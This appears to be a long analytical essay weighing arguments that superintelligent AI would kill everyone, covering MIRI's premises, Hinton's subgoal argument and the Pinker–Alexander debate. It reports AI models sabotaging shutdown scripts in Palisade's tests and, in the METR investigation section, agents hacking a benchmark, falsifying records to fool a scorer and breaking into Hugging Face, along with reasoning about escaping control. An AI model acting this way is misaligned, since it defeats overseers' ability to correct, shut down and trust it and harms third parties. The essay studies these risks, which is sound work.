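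In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) attacks the chess analogy. Kaveh is a physicist and science-fiction writer who has always assumed that superintelligence is possible. He complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. In chess, a spectator can be sure that the stronger player will win without knowing how. Kaveh argues that the physical world is different because hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time and nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being noticed.

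Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone by 2030. His objection is most convincing against a schedule that short and less convincing against an AI that can wait. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable before it attacks, and people who had come to depend on it might move the material for it. Engineered microbes would also require moving far less material than factories do. Kaveh has still found a weak point in MIRI's argument, because MIRI says that predicting the specifics "seems impossible today", and a plan with no specifics is hard to check for bottlenecks.

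The last premise is that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals, but the methods have to work on AIs that would succeed if they tried to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call this difference the gap between before and after. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse great power by giving him power in a board game while he knows he is being watched. Like the fourth premise, this one is a forecast, and the comparison explains it but is not evidence for it.

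### Multiplying the premises

The book's title assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, so its claim depends on only the last four premises. A reader who wants to turn them into a single figure can multiply four probabilities, each one conditional on the premises before it:

P(everyone dies | superintelligence) = P(2) × P(3 | 2) × P(4 | 2, 3) × P(5 | 2, 3, 4)

If each of the four premises has a probability of 80%, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. A reader can therefore find every premise quite likely and still think the conclusion is probably false. For the result to reach 95%, each premise needs a probability of about 98.7%.

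| Probability of each premise | Four premises together | Five premises together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 33% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 98.7% | 95% | 94% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% |

The last column applies to a different claim, by MIRI's research leadership, that the chance of extinction is "upward of 90%" if governments make no aggressive response soon. This estimate isn't conditional on superintelligence, so it also depends on the first premise. To reach 90%, the five premises would have to be at least 97.9% likely on average.

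The product of the premises' probabilities can never be higher than the lowest of them. A reader who gives three of the premises a probability of 95% each and the fourth 10% ends up at about 9%, so for that reader only the fourth premise is worth arguing about.

Yudkowsky objects to breaking arguments into stages like this. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the objection with a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best an even chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The forecast may have been reasonable beforehand, but Silver's method implied that even after passing the first four stages, Trump would have only a 25% chance of passing the last two. By then, a sensible observer would have concluded that he was a much stronger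 candidate than he had seemed.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of how a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky says people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and even those who remember don't change their minds enough when they only imagine that those stages have happened. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome.

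An example with invented numbers shows how large the first of these errors can be. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the four premises is 95% likely, and if it is easy, each is 65% likely. Each premise is then 80% likely on its own, and multiplying the four as if they were independent gives 41%. But the premises tend to be true or false together. The correct answer is 50%, the average of 81% (the hard case) and 18% (the easy case). If the reader learned that the first three premises were true, the probability of the fourth would rise from 80% to 88%, because AI would then probably be hard to control.

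The estimate also depends on which outcome is divided into steps. If someone lists four things that must go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance, survival comes out at 41% and extinction at 59%, without any new evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a low probability reached by multiplying a long list of guesses, but it isn't a reason to believe a high one. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and it implies that a conclusion that requires four premises can't be more likely than any of them. Someone who is 95% sure that everyone would die must either be at least 95% sure of each premise or know of another route to extinction that doesn't need them all.

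### The evolution analogy

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the premises deserve far less confidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, so they have a stake in MIRI's conclusion being wrong. But readers can check much of their reasoning for themselves.

Barnett and colleagues accept that evolution resembles gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, in that both make repeated small adjustments towards an objective. But evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, so it can shape motives only crudely. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, which makes it more like the learning that goes on inside a brain. In that kind of learning, they write, "You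 do get what you train for." For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to think so too.

MIRI had already granted that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but it holds that the two are alike in the relevant way, since both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them. S.K., a blogger who answered the Mechanize essay passage by passage, counters the point about upbringing by noting that moral rules against extramarital sex have not reliably prevented it.

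Another reply doesn't depend on evolution. Training scores only what a network does, so if two networks with different goals would behave identically in every training situation, training can't favour the one with the intended goal, however finely it adjusts the connections. Barnett and colleagues have shown that developers have far more control than evolution did, but that control extends only to the situations they train on. How an AI will behave in new situations, particularly ones where it has much more power, is still unknown. Experience with people suggests that values often carry over into new situations but sometimes don't.

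One of the disputed cases suggests that both sides may be partly right. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering. S.K. says that the training had rewarded flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid it. If so, OpenAI got the behavior it trained for, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but not the behavior it wanted. In MIRI's terms, this is a failure of outer alignment, the half of the problem that MIRI considers less fundamental.

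The analogy with evolution therefore shows that optimising for one thing can produce a desire for something else. But evolution is a single case with a different mechanism, so it can't show that the same thing is nearly certain to happen in AI. The third premise must be nearly certain for the conclusion to reach 95%.

### Human and alien misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing AI systems, mainly in the book's online appendix. Barnett and colleagues quote six items from it:

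- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

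According to the appendix, these cases are exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and they contrast sharply with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots are no more antisemitic than most people. They are also unimpressed that AI behaves strangely when users deliberately try to confuse it, because they see no reason to expect that a superintelligence will face inputs chosen to confuse it.

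S.K. replies that some of the behaviour really is alien. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it online, and S.K. says that some Claude models share the fascination. S.K. also says that nobody was trying to confuse Grok, that xAI had merely told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that few human employees would respond to that instruction by posing as Hitler.

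The appendix compares only two theories, alien drives and easy niceness, and its six cases count against the second. Barnett and colleagues have added a third, that AI picks up human drives from human writing. Blackmail and cheating are roughly as likely on that theory as on the alien one, so most of the list doesn't help choose between those two. The spirals favour the alien theory somewhat, but they are a harmless oddity, far from indifference to human life.

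It is also unclear how much safer human drives would make AI. Barnett and colleagues note that Yudkowsky and Soares accept making humans more intelligent, and argue that superintelligent AI should be equally acceptable if it is morally similar to humans. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay called the question of alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would already be a grave danger. Similarly, S.K. argues that if AI has human drives, making it safe could be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis.

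These replies support a weaker conclusion than the book's. A selfish or tyrannical AI with human drives might keep people alive as subjects, admirers or company. The claim that *everyone* dies depends on the AI not caring about people at all. If Barnett and colleagues are right about human drives, the fourth premise is less likely to be true, though another kind of catastrophe remains possible.

### Safety by iteration

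Barnett and colleagues dispute the fifth premise. They argue that cars, planes and electricity became safer because engineers released one version after another and fixed what went wrong, and they see no reason why AI should be different. In their view, the gap between before and after would be sharp only if AI went from helpless to all-powerful at once. They expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers see problems and correct them. They compare AI in this period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's models, which they say became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any grand solution to alignment, because the company kept releasing models and patching the faults that appeared.

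Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this. They ask readers to imagine enslaving young dragons, and say it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, since the adults would roast their captors either way. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That reply is fair, and the dragons only make the argument more vivid.

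The book's later chapters, as S.K. summarises them, contain a better argument than the one about dragons. Current models can probably tell when someone is testing them, and future models will probably know whether they are able to escape or take over. An AI that knows it can't succeed has no reason to try, so developers might learn little from years of good behaviour about what it would do once it could succeed.

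Iteration works on faults that people can see and survive. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can fix such faults, and it makes the fifth premise less likely than it would be if every new model had been harder to control than the last. Whether the record should reassure anyone about superintelligence depends on whether any dangerous fault stays hidden until the AI is too powerful to correct. Slow progress gives developers more chances to find such a fault but doesn't ensure that they will. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that such a fault must exist.

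### Falsifiability

In the title of their Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues charge that no observation could count against the book's theory. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence, but they say a theory about training should predict something about the systems people are training now. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

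Barnett and colleagues find the clearest sign of this in how the book treats good behaviour by an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's claim to be friendly is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its developers trained it until it said so. They add that most of the goals that could lead an AI to act nicely would turn out badly once it became powerful. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could lead someone to share food, and perhaps most of the possible ones are not generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned. They also accuse Yudkowsky of failing to foresee today's language models and then claiming that his theory had always been compatible with them. They say the book is structured like theology, because it reasons at length about all-powerful beings that nobody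 has observed and ends with either salvation or doom.

The cookie example works against one form of the argument, because the number of possible bad goals matters only if training is about as likely to produce one goal as another. MIRI compares the possible outcomes to lottery tickets, most of which lose, but training doesn't pick outcomes at random as a lottery does. On the other hand, people trust the colleague because they know from long experience that people rarely poison their co-workers, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. A phrase that an AI was trained to say is also weak evidence of its sincerity.

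Commenters on the forum copy of the essay object that it treats only experiments as evidence. One argues that the danger appears only in very capable systems. If so, experiments on weaker systems can't be expected to reveal it, and logical arguments are all anyone has. That follows, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rests on premises about how machines will behave, and logic alone can't establish those.

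A more interesting reply uses the fourth mark of a checkable claim, a prediction that rival views do not share. Suppose one person expects superintelligence to kill everyone and another expects it to turn out well, but both expect AI to grow more capable and independent in the same way until it arrives. Events before then will not favour either view. If that makes the first view unfalsifiable, the second is unfalsifiable too. But both people also predicted that AI would come to act independently. That prediction was risky when set against the view that AI never would, and it was right.

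This reply answers the charge only as a complaint against one side. It also creates a problem for Yudkowsky, because if the evidence so far can't separate the two views, it gives readers no reason to change their initial estimates. A reader who began at 50% would need evidence and arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of 19 to reach 95%, and one who began at 20% would need a ratio of 76. The less of that ratio comes from observations, the more must come from arguments, and the main arguments for the third, fourth and fifth premises are analogies and forecasts. Someone who is 95% sure that superintelligence would be safe has the same problem.

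The disagreement can still be tested. Mechanize predicts that developers will go on finding and fixing faults as AI becomes more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that control will fail at some point, and MIRI expects deception to become a more serious problem as AI grows more capable. These predictions differ well before anyone builds a superintelligence, so evidence from the next few generations of AI could favour one side.

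### The book after a year

On the first anniversary of the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that "a lot has changed". In their account, AI agents learned to do software tasks that take a person hours, Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state, and agents at OpenAI escaped and broke into other companies' systems. A day earlier, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) had urged readers to heed the warning signs immediately.

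These events support some premises much more than others. The gains in ability fit the first premise, which the book's main critics had mostly accepted. The escapes fit the second, since the agents overcame obstacles that people had put in their way. They also support part of the third, that developers don't reliably get the behaviour they want, and count against the view that AI was already easy to control.

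These incidents do less to show whether Yudkowsky and Soares or Barnett and colleagues are right, because Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, as one of the most plausible future risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidents like these had a 60% chance of happening by now if the book's theory is right and a 30% chance if Barnett and colleagues are right. The ratio is 2, so a reader who had given the book's theory a 20% chance would now give it 33%, which is a substantial change but still far from 95%. The incidents also fit Barnett and colleagues' account of how technology becomes safer, because OpenAI survived them and could study them. They would support the fifth premise if similar failures kept returning in more capable models despite the fixes, because that would mean iteration isn't working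 as Barnett and colleagues expect.

### The five marks applied to each premise

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises". That is fair about the book, but not about MIRI's essay, *The Problem*. The table applies the five marks of a checkable claim to the whole case, and its last column is based on the essay.

| Premise | Defined terms | Stated steps | Public evidence | Prediction that rivals reject | Result that would change MIRI's mind |
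|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI far exceeds humans | Yes | Yes | Plenty | Few rivals still reject it | Roughly: two decades without it |
| 2. It pursues goals | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | None given |
| 3. Its goals are the wrong ones | Loosely | Yes | Some, and disputed | In part | None given |
| 4. It kills everyone | Yes | In outline | Almost none | Hardly any before the event | None given |
| 5. No second attempt | Loosely | Yes | Little | Yes, if someone locates the gap | None given |

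The last column's entry for the first premise is generous, because MIRI says only that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. That is a mild commitment, though it does include a date. MIRI also says nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This is a condition for changing the policy, and MIRI doesn't say what findings would justify such a consensus.

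The second premise is easier to check than it looks. MIRI claims that being good at long projects and being goal-oriented are essentially the same thing. An AI that could run an engineering project for months, yet readily accepted interruptions, changes to its instructions and being switched off, would be strong evidence against the claim that persistence leads to resisting control. MIRI could reply that the AI was only pretending, so it would help if MIRI said beforehand what evidence it would accept.

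The main trouble with the third premise is that "wrong" covers any goal an AI's developers didn't intend, whether that is flattering users or something that leaves the AI indifferent to whether people live. Only such indifference leads to the fourth premise, so evidence of flattery shouldn't count as evidence for it. Researchers could test part of the third premise by extending the "Sleeper Agents" experiment. One team would give a model a hidden aim, and another team that didn't know the aim would try to find it. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, MIRI's claim that developers can't verify an AI's goals would lose much of its support.

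The fourth premise does worst, as any forecast of extinction would, but parts of it can still be studied. Engineers and biologists can estimate how quickly self-replicating machines or microbes could spread and how much of the preparation would be visible. Kaveh finds this kind of detail missing.

In the fifth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares define the gap by what an AI could do, which is kill everyone and resist correction, but a reader can't tell from that definition how close a given model is to the gap. Developers could at least record, before releasing each model, which of their earlier safety fixes they expect to hold, and then publish how many failed. Barnett and colleagues should expect the failures to become rarer or easier to repair as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a good record and still say that the gap lies ahead, so they would need to state in advance how many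 successes, at what level of model ability, would make them less confident.

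## Hinton's argument that AI will seek control

Yudkowsky and Soares argue at book length that a capable AI would resist interference. Hinton usually makes a similar argument in a few minutes of an interview. He says an AI with a goal will work out smaller goals of its own, and that staying in operation and gaining control help with nearly any goal. He also expects digital systems to become more intelligent than people, partly because they can pool what they learn much faster. And he knows of very few cases where a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one.

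### From a goal to subgoals

A subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Most subgoals, such as preheating an oven, help only with particular tasks, but a few help with almost everything. Money, for instance, is useful to people with very different ambitions, and Hinton thinks control would be just as widely useful to an AI.

Ma reports a September 2026 interview in which Hinton imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that it should get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that getting rid of them probably wasn't what they meant.

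So Hinton's main worry isn't an AI that takes its instructions too literally. On this point he is closer than he may seem to some of his critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. A common objection to that story is that an AI clever enough to do this would know that nobody wanted it done. Hinton can accept the objection, because an AI can know what people want without giving it priority. He says of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

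An example with invented numbers shows why survival would become a subgoal. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being switched off, which would leave it no chance of finishing its task, and a 60% chance of finishing if it keeps running. Its overall chance of success is 54%. Disabling the off switch raises that to 60%, whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices. An agent whose only goal was to finish would therefore disable the switch, even if it had no fear of death.

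This result depends on the agent having only one aim. If training has also made the agent averse to interfering with the switch, and that aversion outweighs a gain of six percentage points, it will leave the switch alone. The arithmetic shows what an agent with a single aim would do, but not how closely real systems resemble one.

Hinton treats control in the same way. He said in an interview that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it, but would still often take control because "that's the way to get stuff done". People with bad intentions could also give an AI a harmful goal, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

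### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton has explained in lectures since 2023 why he thinks digital intelligence has an advantage over the biological kind. What a neural network has learned consists of its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Two computers running the same network with the same weights behave in effectively the same way, so a developer can make a thousand identical copies and give each one different material to study. Each copy works out how its weights should change in the light of what it has read. The developer averages those changes and applies the average to every copy. If w stands for the weights, N for the number of copies and gᵢ for the change that copy i works out, then:

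new w = w + (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every copy has now learned something from all the material, though each has read only a thousandth of it. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections, and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and her students have to reconstruct it from them.

Hinton puts the content of a sentence at roughly 100 bits. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, could pass on 16 trillion bits in one exchange, about as much as 160 billion sentences. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of the bits in a set of weight changes carry little knowledge, and a short sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the subject. Still, the method works, and developers use it to train large models by spreading the work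 over many processors and combining the results.

But fast sharing only spreads what some copy has learned. If none of the thousand copies has seen the result of an experiment, averaging their weights won't reveal it. Developers also usually keep a model's weights fixed once it is in use, so copies working in different offices don't automatically learn from one another's work. The argument makes it plausible that AI could come to know far more than any person, but it gives less reason to think that this knowledge would include whatever is needed to take control.

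### Less intelligent parties in control

Hinton claims that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones, which allows for exceptions. Some parasites control their hosts by changing their behaviour. Hinton's favourite exception is a baby, which in a sense controls its mother, since its crying gets her out of bed. Human institutions offer milder cases, such as an elected minister who directs officials cleverer than she is, though there the gap in intelligence is small and both sides live under the same laws.

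These examples don't refute the claim, since Hinton says only that they are rare. Its implications for AI are less clear. People can design an AI, choose everything it learns from, and test thousands of copies before releasing one. No animal ever did this with the more intelligent animal that later dominated it. The parasites can control hosts more complex than themselves because evolution has fitted them closely to those hosts. People may be able to shape AI in a comparable way by training it. However, a parasite usually controls only one or two behaviours, in a host that isn't trying to outwit it.

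Hinton's observation is therefore a reason to doubt that people will keep control simply because they have it now. It doesn't show that deliberate efforts to keep control must fail, because almost none of the natural cases involved such efforts.

### Building AI that cares for people

Hinton drew a remedy from the example of the baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would keep looking after people once it was more intelligent than they are. A mother could easily overpower her baby, but the baby is safe because she doesn't want to. Ma quotes a more cautious version from 2026, in which Hinton says that if AI becomes more intelligent "and its main concern is our well-being, then maybe we're safer".

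This proposal fits the rest of his reasoning, because if an agent's subgoals come from its goal, the most direct way to change them is to change the goal. A carbon-reducing AI that cared most about people would still try to keep running, but it would have no reason to harm them to do so.

The proposal has two serious difficulties. The first is that nobody knows how to instil such a concern reliably, a problem MIRI calls inner alignment. Hinton admitted in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to do it technically. The second is that a caring AI might still take control. Parents constantly overrule their children, often for good reasons, and Hinton expects even a benevolent superintelligence to push people aside when its task requires it. His remedy is meant to keep people safe after they have lost control, so someone who values self-government might reject it even if it worked.

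Developers could test a modest version of the proposal now. They could train one model to put the interests of everyone affected ahead of finishing its task, train a second model normally, and give both tasks that they can't complete within the rules. If the first model broke the rules as often as the second, that would count against the proposal.

### An experiment with shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a controlled test of the survival step in 2025. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish describe giving models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown or tamper with the shutdown program and carry on.

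In the team's early tests, OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the program in 79 of 100 runs when nothing in its instructions told it to accept shutdown. When a sentence telling it to allow itself to be shut down was added, it tampered in 7 of 100. Nobody had given the model the aim of staying on, so the 79 runs are good evidence that such an aim can arise from an ordinary task. The added sentence was the only difference between the two sets of runs, so the drop to 7 is equally good evidence that it removed most of the behaviour.

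The remaining seven runs have an innocent explanation. The model had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, and it may simply have given the wrong instruction priority. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made clear in the test which instruction came first, the resistance disappeared. The Palisade team then tested more models and more wordings. Clearer instructions often reduced the resistance, but some models still sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite explicit orders not to.

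Confusion about priorities can't easily explain those later results, but they still come from an artificial setting where tampering was easy and hurt nobody. The models also had a task left to finish, so the results are evidence that models may seek survival as a means to an end, as Hinton describes, but not evidence that they want to survive for its own sake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hinton cites the attack in support of his argument. He said that rogue agents communicating with one another sounded like science fiction a few years ago, and that this has now come true (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

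The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, along with the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

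OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use didn't allow a break-in. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat, discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared system, and began to cooperate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

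Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. METR believes OpenAI never ran that check. If so, the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the answers they already had.

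METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
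| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For around 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer. This corrects OpenAI's first explanation, which, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that its agents broke in to steal solutions.

### How well the attack fits Hinton's argument

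The attack supports the basic step in Hinton's argument, from goals to subgoals. OpenAI asked the agents to break into one program by one route. From this they derived other aims, which were to learn about the scorer, falsify records and get into another company's computers. The third row of the table comes closest to what Hinton says about control. Two-thirds of the agents aimed to get infrastructure or credentials in general, which might be useful for many purposes.

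It also supports his distinction between understanding an instruction and following it. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded it was permitted. One agent justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. A few showed restraint. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another stopped a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would manipulate a real person. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

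The attack fits Hinton's argument least well on survival. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent had a very large budget left, and when others pressed it to give that budget up, it decided "Sacrifice rational." Another hesitated, writing that its "gut says don't throw away" what remained, and then apparently agreed too.

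Part of this is compatible with survival being only a subgoal, since an agent that considers its own task lost has little reason to keep running. But many agents also did work that they recognised would help only the others. An AI concerned mainly with achieving its given goal wouldn't do that, so Hinton's description of current systems is too simple. It is hard to say whether the truth is more reassuring. Agents that readily give up their own runs should be easier to switch off individually, but agents that help each other break rules are harder to supervise as a group.

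Ma also reports Hinton as saying that the agents conspired to deceive human researchers, which goes further than METR's evidence. The agents tried hard to mislead the automated scorer, and at least 96 of the records contain falsified outputs, all of which seem to be small tests. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The clearest examples were misleading labels on malicious material that agents sent to Hugging Face. The difference matters to Hinton's conclusion because deceiving the people in charge would be a way of escaping their control, whereas misleading the scorer is cheating on a test. METR's investigation covers events only up to 13 July, so worse deception may have come later.

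None of the motives in the table involves harming people, and METR reports no agent that wanted to remove or rule humans. The attack is therefore evidence that AI agents will pursue aims nobody gave them, by means they know to be off limits, when those aims seem useful for a task. To accept Hinton's "significant chance" of extermination on this evidence, a reader also has to believe that much more capable agents would behave the same way, that harming people would be useful for their tasks, and that nobody would stop them.

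### Innocent explanations of the attack

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. An agent trained to be persistent will try increasingly strange things when the permitted methods can't work, so a better benchmark might have produced no attack. In addition, about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and never meant to release.

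Another explanation is that the agents were following instructions from the wrong party. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. When the agents found the messages, they may have treated the requests and assignments in them as legitimate instructions. And because the exercise was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work.

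These explanations make the agents look less sinister, but they don't weaken Hinton's argument much, since he never said that AI needed bad intentions. People will often give AI tasks that turn out to be impossible, and teams of agents will often be able to send each other messages. The explanations do affect how general the behaviour is likely to be. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents that OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an AI with an ordinary job would do something similar, because most agents never used the board, which lowers the first figure, and most of those on it were already trying to cheat, which raises the second.

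METR's findings also have weaknesses. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% of the agents, to search and classify them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that the model had lied. The investigators had no time to check the table of motives in detail. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI left that out.

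OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and it acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blames OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wants access like that of a US air-crash investigator. These are reasons to suspect that METR's account is too mild in places, but they give little reason to doubt that the attack happened roughly as METR describes, since Hugging Face published its own timeline.

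### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Hinton's argument assumes that AI will be more intelligent than people, but Pinker doubts that "more intelligent than people" means what Hinton needs it to mean. In autumn 2026, Pinker debated this in open letters with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and ends in omniscience. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him as saying that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it also needs knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment.

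A drug trial illustrates the second point. Even a very intelligent chemist can't work out all of a new drug's side effects by thinking. Someone has to give it to patients and wait. Taking control of a country would depend on many facts of this kind, such as which soldiers would obey a strange order. An AI might prove theorems no person could and still have no special advantage in finding out those facts. Robbins (2026) asks "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice.

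Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He agrees that progress must level off eventually, but he knows of no good reason to think it will do so just below human level.

He also reminds Pinker of an earlier dispute. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, describes how Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by what it could do. For example, GPT-3 failed to say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to stop making these mistakes. Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, answered "Perhaps,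 though I doubt it", because he thought that huge amounts of training text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander writes that by 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

The two men disagreed on this prediction, and Alexander was right. The result also counts against Pinker's reason for doubt, since models trained in broadly the same way went much further than he thought they could without a model of the world, though perhaps they acquired one. But Pinker had added at the time that avoiding the blunders wouldn't show that AI was approaching general intelligence. This protects his broader view from the failed prediction, but it also makes it harder to say what would count against that view.

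Alexander's other evidence is the general factor, or g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number. Alexander cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, in primates and across animal species. He says AI models show it too. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

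A general factor doesn't have to be a single ability, though. An earlier critique of Alexander, *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, gives the example of a score for overall football skill, which would predict results well and might even work for basketball, although two players with the same score could have quite different skills. It also cites a correlation of 0.72 between the maths and verbal sections of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The square of that is 0.52, so differences in one score account for only about half of the variation in the other.

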